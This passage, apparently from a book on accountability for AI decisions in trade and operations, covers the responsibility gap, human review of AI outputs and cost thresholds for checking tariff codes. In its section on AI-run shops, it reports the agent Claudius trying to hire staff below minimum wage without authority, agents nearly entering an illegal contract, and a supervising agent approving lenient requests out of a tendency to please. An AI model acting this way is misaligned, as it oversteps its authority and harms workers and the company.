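Helen Marsh might object that she is being asked to answer for errors nobody can foresee. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) makes this objection into a general argument. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. He uses "responsibility" to mean roughly what companies mean by accountability.

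An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described is therefore responsible for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are at fault, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning while in use breaks this arrangement, because nobody can specify in advance everything it will do. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error,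 so some errors are unavoidable. Human supervision often can't solve the problem, because companies use these machines for work that is too fast for people or in places where no expert is available. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines cause, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot solve this problem.

The argument applies only partly to the importer. Most language models do not learn from each case they handle, so the company can test a version and expect similar results until the vendor replaces it. But the model is still opaque, and nobody can list in advance the products it will misread. The importer expects about 200 of its 10,000 lines to be wrong each month but does not know which ones. Matthias thinks such statistical knowledge does not help to assign responsibility. He argues that even if 97% of lifts ran within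 1% of their best performance, this would not rule out errors.

That seems too strict. An employer also knows only roughly how often her clerks make mistakes, and we still expect her to arrange suitable checks. The importer may not deserve blame for failing to predict that the system would misread the pump parts, but it would deserve blame if it expected 200 errors a month and had no way to find them.

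The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a fuller reply in 2018. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but also applied their account to self-driving cars. They argued that people can control a system without directing each of its actions, as long as two conditions hold.

The first is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A classification system could similarly learn to treat everything from one supplier as a pump part. The importer can check for this by changing only the supplier's name on a test invoice and seeing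 whether the code stays the same, as it should. If the correct code depends on the material, the importer can also change steel to plastic and check that the code changes.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be able to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that accuracy drops sharply for very short product descriptions, but think that checking is the customer's job. Helen Marsh knows that she answers for the codes, but believes that the vendor's accuracy figure applies to all her products. Nobody meets the tracing condition, because no one person has both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Marsh could meet it if the vendor had to disclose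 known weaknesses and she tested the system on her own products before signing the record.

This account does not specify whose reasons a system should follow, or how reliably. The importer's system might learn from old entries to prefer codes with low duty rates, because the company's staff always did. It would then follow the company's reasons well but customs law badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still serve bad ends. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also finds an ambiguity in the concept and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the concept more easily. Tracing can lead back from an operator to a designer who failed to understand the system, but it does not establish how a court should divide a loss among several companies that each understood part of the system.

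A simpler reply to Matthias is that choosing to use a system is itself grounds for being held responsible. A manager who assigned tariff codes by tossing a coin would still be responsible for the errors. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that what looks like a system's own decision results from permissions, training and deployment that people chose, and that calling the system "autonomous" hides those choices. This reply is strong in trade because the importer could usually have kept paying specialists to classify every line. Since it keeps the savings from using the system, it should also bear the losses.

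But many people make choices about the system. The chief operating officer permitted it, the vendor selected its underlying model, and another company trained that model. Medsker and Virmani emphasise that no single participant controls the whole chain. The reply also barely helps decide how much blame anyone deserves, because a manager who tested the system for three months and one who relied on a sales presentation both chose to deploy it.

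Deploying the system may sometimes have been right. One of Matthias's examples is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. A clinic that used it after proper testing might deserve no blame for a wrong diagnosis, because the alternative was no diagnosis. Someone would still owe the patient an explanation and perhaps compensation.

So the gap Matthias describes is hardest to close for blame. People can agree in advance who will explain an error and who will pay for it, and the law often already settles who pays, as it does for the importer of record. Whether it is also fair to blame Helen Marsh depends largely on what she could have known and done.

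### When the nearest person takes the blame

Organisations can also close the gap unfairly, by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and often its designers and managers.

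During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. News reports concentrated on human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that people blamed them for decisions made with wrong information and paid less attention to those who had designed the control room and run the plant.

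The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them from relying too much on the automation. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so the idea of a crumple zone should not excuse her entirely, but Uber also contributed to the accident, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against it.

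At the importer, the specialist who clicks "approve" is most at risk of being blamed. Her name is on every line she accepted, while the decision to give her too many lines may be recorded only in last year's budget. Koch and Wellbrock warn companies against using employees as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. They argue that a reviewer needs time, criteria, access to evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct an output.

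### Information, time, competence and the power to refuse

Matthias's account of control requires knowledge of the facts and a real alternative, and tracing adds an understanding of the system. These are of little use to someone who has no time to act on them. Together with Koch and Wellbrock's practical list, these requirements suggest checking whether every person named in a delegation record has the information, the time, the competence and the power to refuse.

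A specialist reviewing pump parts needs the product drawing and the list of materials. She can learn almost nothing about whether a code is right from the code and a confidence score of 0.91. Helen Marsh needs error rates for each product family, preferably with the duty at stake, and the chief operating officer needs to know how many cases are waiting for review.

A full-time specialist who receives 600 cases a month has 16 minutes for each, but only four if the number rises to 2,400. If reading a drawing and comparing it with the tariff takes ten minutes, she can't review all 2,400 cases properly, even before she gets tired.

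Operators can lose competence while an automated system works well. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, held the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. Elish uses the crash as another example of how automation can leave operators to take the blame. The pilots were qualified and had the authority to fly the plane, but their training had not prepared them for this situation.

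People who have the power to refuse must be able to use it in practice. Helen Marsh may withdraw the system's authority at any time, but she will hesitate if this would stop all 10,000 lines. The list of approved codes makes her power usable, because staff can keep filing repeat products from it. The specialists would then have to classify only new products, which would take 30 hours a month if 60 arrive and each takes half an hour. She also has little real power if the sales director can overrule her whenever a customer is waiting, or if her bonus depends on how few lines she delays.

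If the answer to any of the questions is no, the company should provide what is missing or move the accountability to the person who could have provided it. For example, when a specialist has four minutes for a ten-minute check and misses an error, the executive who set the staffing level should be accountable for the error.

Employees could misuse this rule, since almost anyone can claim afterwards that they lacked time. The company can reasonably expect them to report the problem when it arises, and hold them to account if they don't. But a junior specialist may be afraid to complain to the manager who set her targets. The auditor should ask reviewers privately whether they can do the work, and compare their answers with the number of cases they receive.

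### Two rules from transport

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from a person who cannot be expected to control the machine. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the *user-in-charge*) generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company behind the vehicle's authorisation (the *authorised self-driving entity*), order it to correct the problem or suspend the authorisation.

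The user-in-charge is still responsible for other things, such as insuring the car. If the car signals the person to take over, it must give them enough time to do so. Once that time is up, they are responsible for the driving again. The protection covers only authorised vehicles, so it would not help the safety driver of an unauthorised prototype like the one in Arizona. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

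A working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of automation. The master may work on shore but must have the means to intervene. Under a timetable the IMO adopted in June 2025, a voluntary code was due in May 2026. A mandatory code is to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Until then, shipowners have to follow conventions written largely for ships with crews.

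Keeping a person responsible is easier to justify at sea because existing law gives shipmasters unusual power. The main safety convention forbids a ship's owner or charterer to stop the master from making a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety. Shipping companies must also designate a person on shore with direct access to top management. An importer could give its auditor the same access.

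But a shore-based master with legal power may still lack the information or time to use it. If she were watching six ships and two had emergencies at once, she might have time to save only one. She would still be the legally responsible master of the other. The UK approach avoids this unfairness to the individual, but it relies on a regulator to find out what the company did wrong. No regulator authorises an importer's classification system in this way, so the importer's own auditor has to do more of the investigating.

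The importer can use both approaches. Specialists don't see most of the lines for repeat products, so Helen Marsh, rather than the specialists, should answer for errors in those lines on the company's behalf. A decision to release an order after a possible sanctions match is more like a master's decision. A named analyst should make it with the buyer's documents in front of her, and nobody in sales should be able to overrule her.

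## Where in the workflow human judgement improves the result

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still add little if she steps in at the wrong point in the workflow. The planner who manages the example importer's stock of pump parts could contribute in four ways. She could correct the inputs, for instance by raising the sales forecast when a customer tells her it will open a second factory. She could approve or change every order the system proposes. She could leave ordinary orders to the system and handle only the exceptions. Or she could give the system general guidance once a month, such as telling it to hold less stock over the summer. Researchers have compared some of these arrangements, mostly for decisions about stock and prices, where they can tell fairly quickly from profit who was right.

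### Changing the forecast or the decision

Car parts are hard to stock because a car has about 30,000 of them, most fit no other model, and customers whose cars have broken down will go elsewhere rather than wait. One US retailer built an AI tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal from the shelves. The merchants, who decide what the stores stock, rejected more than half of its recommendations.

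*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether overrides by a retailer's merchants improved profitability. The 12-month trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. Following the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

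The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. If growth-stage products earned a tenth of the profit, the overrides would have had to lower profit on the rest by about 9% to produce the overall loss.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants knew things about new products that the tool could not find in sales records. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who buys them directly from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see early demand that retailers do not, and merchants told the researchers that they talk to manufacturers about it all the time.

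In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the forecast unchanged.

Changing inputs may work better because it uses what the planner knows and leaves the arithmetic to the software. Suppose the importer's system forecasts sales of 40 pumps next month and adds 15 as a safety margin. The company has 10 pumps in the warehouse and 25 on the way, so the system orders 20. The planner then learns that a customer will need 20 more. If she raises the forecast to 60, the system might raise the safety margin to 20 and order 45. If she changes the order herself, she could easily forget the 35 pumps the company has already bought,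 type 60, and end up with 15 too many.

But the two experiments do not prove that people help more by changing inputs than by changing outputs, because they involved different decisions. Merchants may be good at predicting sales and bad at giving up products they once chose. If so, the kind of decision mattered more than the stage at which they stepped in. The tools were also different, and the merchants in the later trial may have had more practice with such software. A company also cannot add the two percentages and expect to gain 10.69% by moving its merchants from outputs to inputs, because each figure has its own baseline. A direct test would use the same merchants and products, and randomly assign whether the merchants could change the forecast or the order.

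The later experiment also showed that a more accurate forecast does not always bring more profit. An importer that misjudges demand by ten units loses far more on a $900 pump than on a $2 seal, and running out may cost more than overstocking. The importer should therefore judge the planner's changes by their effect on profit as well as by the accuracy of her forecasts.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the direct test, with a language model in the merchant's place. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 1,320 stock problems, some with invented demand and some with real sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. In one arrangement, the model estimated demand and delivery times, and a standard formula turned the estimates into an order. In another, the model was given the formula's order and could change it. The researchers scored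 each arrangement by its profit as a share of what the company would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

When deliveries came on schedule, supplying the formula's inputs worked slightly better than changing the final order, scoring 0.537 against 0.525 on the H&M data. When delivery times varied and about a quarter of orders never arrived, changing the final order did better, scoring 0.385 against 0.218. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on the way, so it ordered too little even when the demand estimate was good. People may not behave like a language model, but the same would apply to the importer's planner. She can adjust the forecast when the system's calculation suits the situation, but she needs to be able to change the order itself when it does not.

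### Approving each order or guiding from a distance

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed the stock of up to three H&M products (swimwear, a blazer and trousers) in a web game. Each participant used a different arrangement for each product, assigned at random. Some did not finish, leaving 187 results. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They also ran the formula and the AI on the same products without a person.

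| Arrangement | What the person did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Nothing | 0.376 |
| Formula, then person | Saw the formula's order and set the final one | 0.466 |
| Formula and AI | Nothing | 0.482 |
| Formula and AI, then person | Saw both proposed orders and the AI's reasons, and set the final one | 0.534 |
| Formula and AI, with guidance | Could write advice to the AI every four periods | 0.464 |

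At these scores, a product that could earn $10,000 with perfect planning would earn $5,340 if a person sets each order with the AI's help, $4,820 if the AI works alone, and $4,640 if a person only gives guidance. Having a person set each order beat both alternatives by more than chance could easily explain. The gap between guidance and the AI alone is no larger than the margin of error on the guidance score, so it is weak evidence that guidance did harm.

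Timing is one likely reason approval beat guidance. Participants who set each order departed most from the AI's proposal just after a jump in demand. Someone who could write advice only every four periods might have had to watch the AI place several orders before commenting. Guidance also had to pass through the AI. In the trousers game, some orders never arrived, and the AI sometimes kept counting them as on the way. A participant who noticed this and could set the order might raise the next one from 50 to 120, for example, whereas one who wrote "some orders seem to be missing" depended on the AI to work out the right number.

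A higher average does not by itself mean that anyone worked better with the AI. Suppose that, working alone, the AI scores 0.5, a weak player 0.4 and a strong player 0.6. If the weak player copies the AI and the strong one ignores it, they average 0.55, which beats both the AI's score and the players' unaided average of 0.5. But neither player has beaten the higher of their own solo score and the AI's.

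The researchers could not watch the same person handle the same product with and without the AI, so they compared the scores of two groups. For each person working without the AI, they took the higher of the person's score and the AI's. If 80% of these scores were at or below some level, but only 40% were among people working with the AI, at least 40% of people must have gained from the combination. This minimum was about 60% for the swimwear, 30% for the blazer and 36% for the trousers, with wide margins of error. The average gain by this measure was clear only for the swimwear, and it was slightly negative for the blazer. So the combination helped many participants, but not reliably on every product.

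Orders are also easy to review carefully in a class. The participants were volunteers who managed one product at a time, with no grades or money at stake. A planner with 2,000 products who spent one minute on each weekly order would need more than 33 hours a week, and she might start accepting orders unread, as people who rely on automation tend to do. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models or more frequent, better structured guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap.

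Their result is also unusual. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together often do no better than the better of the two alone. Stock control may suit the combination because the reviewer gets new information every week and can correct last week's order. A tariff specialist often gets no feedback on a code for years, so the gain from 0.482 to 0.534 is weak evidence of what she would add.

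### Which overrides are worth having

Some overrides reveal a cost that the system's designers left out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones, against the replenishment system's advice. They took into account the work of getting goods onto the shelves, which the system ignored.

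The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did while keeping about as many days of stock. If the importer's planner moves every order that would arrive during the monthly stock count, the company should likewise put the date of the count into the system. Her time is better spent on problems that nobody has yet turned into a rule. In a related 2022 study of warehouse packing, as Baek and colleagues summarise it, Sun, Zhang and colleagues showed the value of an algorithm that anticipates how packers will depart from its instructions and allows for it.

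The size of a change can also indicate whether the planner knows something relevant. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined demand forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them. A planner who raises a forecast from 100 to 160 has probably heard about a promotion or a new customer, but one who raises it to 103 may just feel that the number looks low. The importer could ask for a written reason with every change and ignore very small ones. It should not tell planners to make bigger changes, because a bigger change based on a hunch would still be a guess.

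Managers at the fashion retailer Zara often overrode recommended clearance prices out of habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the tool that recommended the prices. It had raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010. Before they had the tool, they had set prices based on how soon the stock would run out, and data from seven clearance campaigns showed that they still did. The longer a product would take to sell out, the more likely they were to depart from the recommended price, although their goal was revenue rather than speed.

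Managers' workload also mattered. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers overrode the tool more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to override it less often when they were busier. A company therefore cannot assume that busy reviewers will approve everything.

Zara first showed managers the revenue figure that the tool was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so they could tell whether the figure was good. Together the two changes raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. The importer's planner would similarly learn little from seeing that an order has an expected cost of $4,100 unless she could also see the expected cost of the order she prefers. Following the tool more often improves results only if the tool is right,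 which Zara had some reason to believe after the pilot.

These studies suggest that a person is most likely to help with a product that has no sales history, a delivery that has gone missing, or an event that will change demand a lot. The importer could treat these cases as exceptions and send its planner every order for a product that it has sold for less than six months or whose last delivery is more than a week late. However, none of the studies compared people who handled only exceptions with people who handled everything.

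These rules use dates because an AI system cannot escalate a problem it has not detected. In the trousers game, the AI would not have escalated the lost orders it had missed. The planner also needs a way to raise an exception herself, since the system has no access to what a supplier told her over lunch.

AI systems may take over some of the adjustments that planners make now. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the travel company Trip.com had an AI agent revise a forecast of daily ticket sales on one Chinese air route over the Spring Festival, when sales fell sharply. Two standard forecasting models missed actual sales in the holiday period by an average of 156% and 263%. The agent looked up what had happened around earlier Spring Festivals and reduced the error to 33%. It could not alter past sales data or the original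 forecast, and the software recorded each change with the evidence for it.

This test covered one route and one holiday, and it compared the agent with other software rather than with an experienced planner. Still, a planner's knowledge of the calendar is a poor reason to keep her in the workflow, because anyone can look up the date of a festival. Her conversations with suppliers are a better reason, as they were for the merchants who stocked new car parts.

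### Agents that run operations alone

Researchers often use the *beer game* to study what happens when a company removes people altogether. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week, they decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries usually take two weeks. Players who forget about beer already on its way order too much, so a small change in customer demand can grow into large swings at the factory, known as the *bullwhip effect*.

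Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same conditions. In the best set-up, the agents' costs were up to 80% lower on average. Some models did well without any special help. Agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower.

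Costs varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. The researchers played the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customer demand. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585, and its worst game cost 2,847, still less than GPT-5 mini's average. The retailer's orders hardly varied between games, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. A company that gets a good result from one trial of an agent may just have been lucky.

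The researchers had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but this did not help. The model's orders still varied widely from one game to the next. It tended to make the same errors every time, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or neglecting beer in transit, so the errors did not cancel out.

A fixed budget that no order could exceed was more useful. It cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for a less stable model, Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Further training on the costs of the whole supply chain improved reliability most, but few importers could do this themselves. A budget is also human guidance, but unlike written advice, it doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. If the example importer's ordering software had blocked every order above $10,000, the agent could not have bought $120,000 of pump seals.

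The beer game has only one product, and its players don't face broken contracts, dishonest customers or employment law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested an agent under more realistic conditions by having it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

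Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop's AI agent, Claudius, had newer models and better tools. It could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. But Claudius still had no access to a payment system, so it needed a person's approval for every purchase. People also delivered the goods and got it out of trouble with customers. The shop therefore made its profits with a person controlling what the agent spent.

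Anthropic also put a second AI agent in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the supervising agent granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, especially a tendency to please people. Companies that use one AI system to approve another's decisions can expect similar trouble if both run on the same model.

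In April 2026, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, gave an agent called Luna more authority. Luna runs Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, selecting the goods, setting prices and planning shifts. It began with $100,000. After about five months, a little over $60,000 remained, and revenue and the cost of the AI were each around $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which relays other German press reports. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) was an early report.

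One unprofitable store is weak evidence about AI managers in general. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, so the store would have lost money on these sales even if the goods and the AI had been free. Many new stores lose money at first, and no human manager ran a similar store for comparison.

### Profitable decisions can still be unlawful

A profitable agent may still break the law. In the more profitable phase of Project Vend, an employee suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its supervising agent were about to go ahead when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. Neither mistake would have stood out in the weekly profit figures, and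 the onion contract might have improved them.

People also had to step in at Andon Market. Luna did not reliably consider employment law unless the staff did, and etailment reports that Andon Labs intervened several times. In August 2026 the press reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. Stan (2026) writes in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

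*Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the lab, which is the legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so Luna had less to do with the dismissal than the headline suggests. If the employee had challenged it, the lab would have had to explain why a policy that nobody had enforced for months now mattered. The lab's founder, Lukas Petersson, considered the dismissal justified, but he has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. A company that chose its agent by profit alone might therefore get one that treats employees worse.

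The same conflict exists in trade. When the importer's system gives a consignment of pump parts the wrong code, profit rises by $2,000 until customs finds the error. When it releases a $60,000 order to a sanctioned buyer, sales rise. If the importer ran the car-parts experiment on these decisions, the specialist who corrects the code and the analyst who stops the order would both appear to reduce profitability. The importer can use profit to decide where its planner should step in on stock orders, as long as every order the system could place is lawful. But the importer has to judge the specialist by whether the codes are correct, and the analyst by whether she identified the buyers correctly.

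## How many cases to send to a person

The importer's specialists can't check the code on every line. At ten minutes a line, checking 10,000 lines a month would take 1,667 hours, the work of more than ten full-time people. The company therefore has to decide which lines to send to a specialist. For most lines, it can compare the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

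Let *p* be the probability that the system's code is wrong, and *L* the average loss if a wrong code goes uncorrected. A reviewer corrects only some of the errors put before her, and that share is her catch rate, *c*. A review therefore prevents an average loss of p × c × L. If it costs *r*, it pays when

p × c × L > r, or equivalently p > r / (c × L).

Suppose a review costs the importer $6, which is ten minutes at $36 an hour. That rate is close to the $34.60 an hour that Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026) paid experts to classify products for *HSCODECOMP*, a test of AI systems on tariff codes. An employer's full cost would be higher. Suppose also that correcting a wrong line takes $100 of staff time on average, and that one wrong line in ten leads to another $3,000 in penalties, interest and legal fees. L is then $400. L excludes unpaid duty because the importer owes it whether or not a specialist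 catches the error.

With a catch rate of 0.7, the threshold is $6 / (0.7 × $400), or about 2.1%. A line with a 5% chance of error is worth reviewing, since the review prevents $14 of losses on average. At a 1% chance, it prevents only $2.80.

If the catch rate falls to 0.35, the threshold doubles to 4.3%. Fewer cases then go to reviewers, because each review catches fewer errors on average. The importer would usually do better to find out why the reviewers miss so many.

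Reviewers also change correct codes to wrong ones. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct codes they see, and each such mistake also costs L, a review causes an average loss of (1 − p) × f × L. The threshold becomes (r + f × L) / ((c + f) × L). If f is 1%, the threshold rises from 2.1% to 3.5%.

### The importer's 10,000 lines

Suppose past entries show that 1,000 of the importer's monthly lines, mostly for new or changed products, each have a 10% chance of a wrong code, and the other 9,000 each have a 1% chance.

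| | 1,000 high-risk lines | 9,000 low-risk lines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes | 100 | 90 |
| Errors that a review of every line would catch | 70 | 63 |
| Loss prevented | $28,000 | $25,200 |
| Cost of review | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Result | $22,000 gain | $28,800 loss |

Reviewing the low-risk lines would take nine times as long and catch fewer errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) reports similar diminishing returns in simulations of systems that send uncertain cases to people.

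The difference is larger if the specialists also change some correct codes to wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of the correct codes they see, reviewing the high-risk lines adds nine errors but still gains $18,400. Reviewing the low-risk lines would catch 63 errors and create 89, so the entries would be less accurate than before.

If the importer reviews only the high-risk lines, 120 wrong lines remain each month, made up of 30 that the specialists miss and 90 that nobody reviews. Those 120 errors cost $48,000 on average. Reviewing all 10,000 lines would still leave 57 errors, plus any that the reviewers introduce.

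Helen Marsh, the head of customs, answers for all 120. She can't claim to be surprised, because she expected the arrangement she chose to leave about that many. The delegation record should include the figure so that the chief operating officer accepts it when he permits the AI's use.

CBP might not accept the calculation as proof of reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm times its size. The importer's rule is similar, but Hand was concerned with harm to other people, and the importer has counted only its own costs. If the average wrong line also costs the government $600 in duty, L is $1,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.9%. Reviewing the 9,000 low-risk lines would then prevent $63,000 of losses for $54,000. Customs law does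 not define reasonable care by Hand's formula, but a company that relies on a cost calculation should expect questions about whose losses it included.

### Staffing and a random sample

The importer has one and a half full-time specialists, or 240 hours a month, for reviews. At ten minutes a line, they can review 1,440 lines a month. The high-risk lines take up 1,000 of these reviews, which leaves 440 for other lines.

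If the company had too few hours to review even the high-risk lines, it should start with those where a review prevents the largest average loss, even if other lines are more likely to be wrong. Reviewing a line with a 3% chance of a $5,000 loss prevents $105 on average, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of a $400 loss prevents $28. Hiring would also make sense, because each extra hour spent on high-risk lines costs $36 and prevents $168 of losses.

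The specialists can review about 360 lines a week, so they fall behind if 400 high-risk lines arrive in one week, even when the monthly total is manageable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies systems that share a limited number of experts, treats the cost of sending a case to a person as varying with the workload. If a delayed line costs the importer $50 in storage, its review costs $56 in total, and the threshold for that line rises to 20%.

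The importer should use the 440 spare reviews to check a random sample of the low-risk lines. The sample contains 4.4 errors on average, and the specialists catch about three of them. That prevents $1,232 of losses, but the reviews cost $2,640. They are still worth doing because they test the assumption that only 1% of low-risk lines are wrong. If the true rate were 3%, the importer would lose $21,600 a month by not reviewing all the low-risk lines.

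A single month gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the sample contains four errors and the specialists find all of them, the true rate is probably between 0.25% and 2.3%, or about 20 to 210 wrong lines. After six months at the same rate, the range narrows to between 0.6% and 1.4%, below the 2.1% threshold. Even if a month's sample contains no errors, about 60 of the 9,000 lines could still be wrong.

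Random sampling is much better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. If the system has given all 100 lines in a product family the wrong code, a random 5% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A single wrong line has only a 5% chance of being included. A specialist still has to notice the error when reviewing the sample.

The sample won't show errors that the specialists miss. If they catch 70% of errors, a true error rate of 1% will look like 0.7%, so the importer has to measure the catch rate separately and divide the result by it. Software should choose the lines, because specialists would tend to pick suspicious-looking ones and make the error rate seem too high.

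### How accurate AI tariff classification is

Error rates of 1% and 10% look optimistic compared with the published tests. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) tested language models on 200 products from CBP's published rulings. Their own model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on more than 18,000 other rulings, got the full ten-digit code right for 40% of the products and the first six digits right for 57.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, without that training, scored 25% and 55.5%. Companies tend to ask for a ruling when a product is hard to classify, so ordinary products are probably easier.

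The products in *HSCODECOMP* are more ordinary. Lan and colleagues took 632 products from an online marketplace, along with their often confusing descriptions. The best system, an agent running on GPT-5 with search tools and product photographs, got 46.8% of the ten-digit codes right, while human experts got 95%. The system got 52.4% right at eight digits, the level that determines the US duty rate.

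In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested the same products with a language model that had to follow the tariff's structure, from broad headings to narrower ones. Its first choice matched the published six-digit code 64.2% of the time, slightly more often than the GPT-5 agent's (62.4%). The published code was among its top three choices for 78.3% of products, so a specialist who chose only from those three would miss it for more than a fifth of products.

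Some of the published codes may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had another language model and then a customs expert examine the 226 cases where the system's code differed from the published one. They judged that the system was clearly wrong in 34 cases and had the better argument in 96. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and in the other 13 the product data was faulty. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8%, but counting the 96 and the 13 as correct gives 515 out of 632, or 81.5%. Even that may be too high, because nobody checked the cases where the codes matched. The 83 borderline cases show that a specialist's correction is sometimes just another defensible opinion. For a valuable product, the importer can ask CBP for a binding ruling.

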